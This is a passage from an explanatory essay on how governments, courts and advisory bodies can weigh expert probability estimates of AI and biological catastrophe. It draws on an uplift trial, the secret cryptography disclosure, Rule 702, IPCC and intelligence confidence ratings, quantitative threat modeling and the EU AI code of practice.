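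A later check went the other way. Active Site, another nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts by 77 people:

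| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and were the least accurate, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. This should worry anyone inclined to trust experts because of knowledge they keep secret.

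The trial also weakens the case for 1.5%, because it shows that an AI model that beats virologists on a written test may not help a beginner with lab work, at least with the models of mid-2025. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised theirs, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together.

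But these people started at 0.3%, in a survey taken after o3 had met the condition for 1.5%. They were also forecasting a slightly broader event, which included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps they doubted that the test mattered, or expected better safeguards, or hadn't heard about o3. Whatever the reason, when one group gives a conditional estimate, another group won't necessarily hold it once the condition is met.

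Short-run results can't show whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under both. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favor the lower figure by ten to one.

### A secret that someone else can inspect

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Moving early is expensive, which suggests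 they believe what they are saying.

Two days earlier, before the companies had come forward, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had vouched for the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The agency's endorsement is strong independent evidence if British mathematicians checked the work themselves, but it adds much less if they relied on American assurances.

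Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret flaw is real, and that a competent inspector would confirm 99% of real flaws and 5% of imaginary ones. Confirmation raises the listener's probability to 95%. The inspector may not need to see the method. Some cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. An inspector could give the expert such a number, wait for the two primes, and multiply them to check. This works only if the attack is fast enough to carry out. If the weakness is smaller and an attack might still take centuries, somebody would have to read the mathematics.

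Confirming that a flaw exists doesn't show how serious it is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that neither the companies nor the US government would identify the affected standards or say whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely. Without those details, people online spread rumors that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Anthropic had published a separate paper that week on possible weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms, which outside cryptographers could judge for themselves. But the public had to take the claim of "no immediate threat" from the secret discovery on trust. That claim is partly a forecast of how soon someone hostile will make the same discovery, which no inspector can verify with a simple calculation.

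An inspector who read a secret threat model for human extinction could confirm that it exists, which would answer Thorstad's first complaint, and perhaps that an experiment behind one of its steps had worked. But to confirm a 3% risk, they would also have to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, how many would succeed and how well governments would respond. The result would be the inspector's own probability, and the public still couldn't see the reasons for it. A threat model can also look plausible even if the catastrophe never happens. If an inspector would call the threat model plausible 90% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 45% of the time when it wasn't, that verdict would raise a listener's estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

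## What should governments and courts require before acting on an estimate?

A person can change careers or give money to a safety charity because an expert put the risk from AI at 10%, without explaining the decision to anyone, but a government that uses the same estimate to stop a company from training a model has to justify itself to the company, voters and perhaps a judge.

### Reasons that people could accept

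Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case against using extinction estimates in policy on the difference between a gambler and a policymaker. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a gambler can accept or ignore unexplained odds on the Kentucky Derby, but a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this principle *public justification*.

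Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Much of the burden would fall on the people and companies who benefit from such models. If the government's only reason is that experts put the risk at 10%, they have no reasoning to examine.

Governments and courts would have more evidence to examine if the danger were an asteroid. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable records or theory for AI. They also think a forecaster's track record can't substitute for these, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

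Officials can also be confused by the numbers they use. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

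Governments can still act without a reliable estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would backfire. The reader thought governments should also make sure that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high.

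### Doing nothing also relies on an estimate

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.2% a year, because half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is assuming that the risk is below 0.2%, even if nobody there has calculated that threshold. It can decide without a precise estimate if it knows whether the risk is above or below 0.2%.

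Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. That is a reasonable default, but a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and they can demand reasons too. The law sometimes puts the burden on whoever creates a risk. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US, for example, must first show that the drug is safe and effective. Drug laws are easier to defend to a skeptic than AI laws, though, because untested drugs had already killed people before legislators passed the laws.

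Waiting for better evidence could also mean waiting too long. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and called for a pause in AI development. He said the figure wasn't precise and reflected how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

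Irving's case for a pause depends more on that last claim than on the 50%. A government can prepare a pause and wait if good evidence will arrive a year before the danger, but if the evidence will only arrive afterwards, waiting for it means acting too late. However, anyone who predicts a disaster can say that proof will come too late, so governments still need a reason to take this prediction more seriously than others. A threat model can provide one, especially if experiments have confirmed some of its steps.

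A government also needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, and a single probability doesn't include that. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be about 0%, but they would still need to deflect it. For asteroids, forecasters can instead estimate what would happen if people did nothing. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to make them useful, and concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe were useless.

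That conclusion goes too far, because forecasters can give separate estimates for different policies. The biosecurity experts in the previous section did this when they estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards. Together, the two numbers are much more useful to a legislator than either alone, although the legislator would still want to know why they differ.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were looking for evidence about one step of the argument for catastrophe. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will study how AI changes society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. They want a broad range of defenses against AI's risks and think society's resilience is the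 most neglected.

They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which worries Evan Hubinger, and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first tests. If later agents pass, a government will have evidence it can show to people who don't share its fears.

### What courts require

US judges have to decide whether to let juries hear experts whose reasoning is incomplete. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs, which had contaminated the fluid in transformers he worked on. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses. They also cited four studies of people, but one found no statistically significant increase in lung cancer deaths, and another didn't mention PCBs.

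In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude expert testimony. It held that courts don't have to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert" (*ipse dixit* is Latin for "he himself said it"). Joiner's experts had qualifications, data and a conclusion, but couldn't show how they got from the data to the conclusion.

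The version of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in force since December 2023 explicitly requires the side calling an expert to persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule leaves room for knowledge that is hard to put into words, but according to its official notes, witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it. A nurse who recognizes infections in newborns could probably do this by pointing to the many babies whose blood tests later confirmed her judgment.

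By these standards, a judge might let Hubinger testify about how AI models behave in training but exclude his 10% estimate, which wouldn't mean the estimate is wrong. A court can be strict because the case still has a default outcome: a plaintiff whose experts can't testify usually loses. A regulator that ignores an estimate still has to decide what to do about the risk. Bodies that advise governments therefore tend to ask experts to describe how good their evidence is instead of excluding weakly supported opinions.

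### Separating likelihood from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, asks its authors to rate both *likelihood*, the probability of an outcome, and *confidence*, which depends on the quality and amount of the evidence and on how far experts agree. The authors must also give a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to their ratings.

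The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change mostly reserves likelihoods for findings in which it has high confidence, but it can still warn about dangers that scientists understand poorly. In 2021 the panel reported that, with very high emissions, it couldn't rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 meters by 2100. It had low confidence in this projection because nobody fully understands how ice sheets break up. A city planning a sea wall can use that warning even without a probability. A similar panel on AI could report that it can't rule out extinction and describe how it might happen, without giving a probability.

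Such a panel would have its own problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the IPCC as a possible model for AI. The experts noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious wording, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to apply similar pressure.

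US intelligence agencies also separate likelihood from confidence. In 2004 Congress ordered reforms after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A directive, ICD 203, now requires analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and to explain the quality of their sources. Where appropriate, they should also say what developments would change their minds. Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a phrase like "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can confuse readers.

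ICD 203 also assigns ranges to words, but these don't suit extinction risks. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, so Hubinger's 10% would count as "very unlikely". The lowest category is 1% to 5%, so no term covers the superforecasters' 0.38%. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, so an intelligence analyst would call a 15% risk "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely".

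### Why equal probabilities can call for different responses

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divided confidence into three parts in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018): how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. In a survey experiment, each part affected how national security professionals judged a risky decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction from AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about them vary widely. An estimate's sensitivity to new information can determine whether to act now or investigate first.

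Suppose two dams each have a 10% chance of failing. A failure would do $100 million of damage, and a $20 million repair would make either dam safe. The expected damage is $10 million per dam, so repairing them doesn't seem worthwhile.

Engineers have already studied the first dam thoroughly and would learn nothing more by inspecting it, but nobody has inspected the second. There is an 80% chance that an inspection would show the second dam to be perfectly sound and a 20% chance that it would find a crack. With a crack, the risk of failure would be 50% and repairs would be worthwhile. Inspecting this dam and repairing it only if it has a crack would cost $4 million on average, plus the price of the inspection. Doing nothing would cost $10 million on average, so the owner should be willing to pay up to $6 million to inspect the second dam and nothing to inspect the first.

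A government that hears "10%" from an AI researcher should likewise ask what could change the number and how soon, since it can't learn either from the number alone. If a year of tests might raise it to 50% or cut it to 1%, the government has a good reason to pay for the tests and to prepare for a pause in case they go badly. If Irving is right that the important evidence won't arrive in time, the AI case is more like the first dam, and the government has to decide using what it already knows.

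### Putting numbers on a threat model

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long combined expert estimates with an explicit mechanism. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI by splitting a chosen threat model into how often someone attempts the harm, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage results. Experts give a range for each part, and a computer combines the ranges.

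Here is an invented example. Criminals try to break into local businesses' computers 20 times a year and lock their files for ransom. An expert thinks each of the following low and high values is equally likely:

| Part of the threat model | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt gets into the computers | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of locking important files after getting in | 10% | 30% |
| Damage from each successful attack | $1 million | $9 million |

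If all three values are low, the expected damage is 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $0.1 million a year. If all three are high, it is $8.1 million. The average across all eight possible combinations is $2 million. A real model has more parts and continuous ranges, so the computer draws thousands of random combinations, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

The result depends heavily on whether the values are linked. If criminals have an AI system that is good at breaking in, it is probably also good at finding and locking important files. In the extreme case, either all three values are low or all three are high:

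| | Average annual damage | Chance that expected damage is above $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Values vary independently | $2.0 million | 12.5% |
| Values are all low or all high | $4.1 million | 50% |

The expert gave the same ranges in both cases, but a regulator who planned to act on at least a one-in-four chance of more than $5 million in expected damage would act in only one of them.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this type. They asked experts how likely each step would be if the previous one had succeeded and the attackers had an AI system that could complete a certain test task. These answers can be used to calculate a new risk estimate whenever a better AI system appears. For a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates,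 discussed their reasons, and estimated again. The specialists disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

In each run of the simulation, the computer used one specialist's answers for every part, which preserved the connections between that person's estimates. The student deciding whether to apply to MIT lost those connections when she averaged her advisers' answers to each question.

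The researchers also had an AI model play five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The estimated increase in total risk from AI was much larger with the specialists' answers than with the model's, in some comparisons over ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the paper's exact numbers for decisions yet.

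A model's numbers still have an advantage over a bare estimate, because specialists can find mistakes in them. To test this, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities and gave all 12, with reasons, to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three false ones. But this was only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data. Someone reviewing the steps to human extinction would have far fewer facts to check them against. A model can also replace one unexplained number with several, as with Carlsmith's premises.

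### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" those models create. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, or by other means. The European Commission was to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

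For each risk, a company must develop scenarios and model how they might unfold. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. The company must also tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. A bare estimate therefore doesn't satisfy the code, though a reasoned argument with no numerical probabilities can. Since the full explanation goes to the AI Office, outsiders may still see few of the reasons.

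According to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies will often need to use at least "the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modeling, and that experts don't agree on what it is.

The workshop's participants described several weaknesses in current methods. Most models assume their parts are independent, as in the first row of the ransomware results, but this is rarely justified. Adding detail makes the problem harder, since a model with five parts has ten pairs that could be linked and one with ten parts has 45. Most models also assume defenders won't adapt. And AI systems used to help estimate the dangers of AI may share the flaws of the systems they assess.

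Nobody can compare a model of AI catastrophe with past catastrophes, and this is the hardest weakness to fix. US aviation rules can limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours because manufacturers can test components and study accident records. AI researchers can test parts of a model, for example by running randomized trials of whether AI helps novices with one step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues also want independent evaluators to check companies' models, and say an organization shouldn't audit a company it sells other services to.

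Even a sound model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its total may be too low. This matters more when a government wants to show that a risk is acceptable than when it wants a reason to act. Suppose regulators will accept up to $5 million of expected damage a year, and a model that covers three of the ten known types of attack puts the damage at $8 million. If those three estimates are sound, the regulators already have a reason to act, because the other seven types can only add to the total. If the model gives $1 million instead, they still don't know whether the damage from all ten types is below $5 million.
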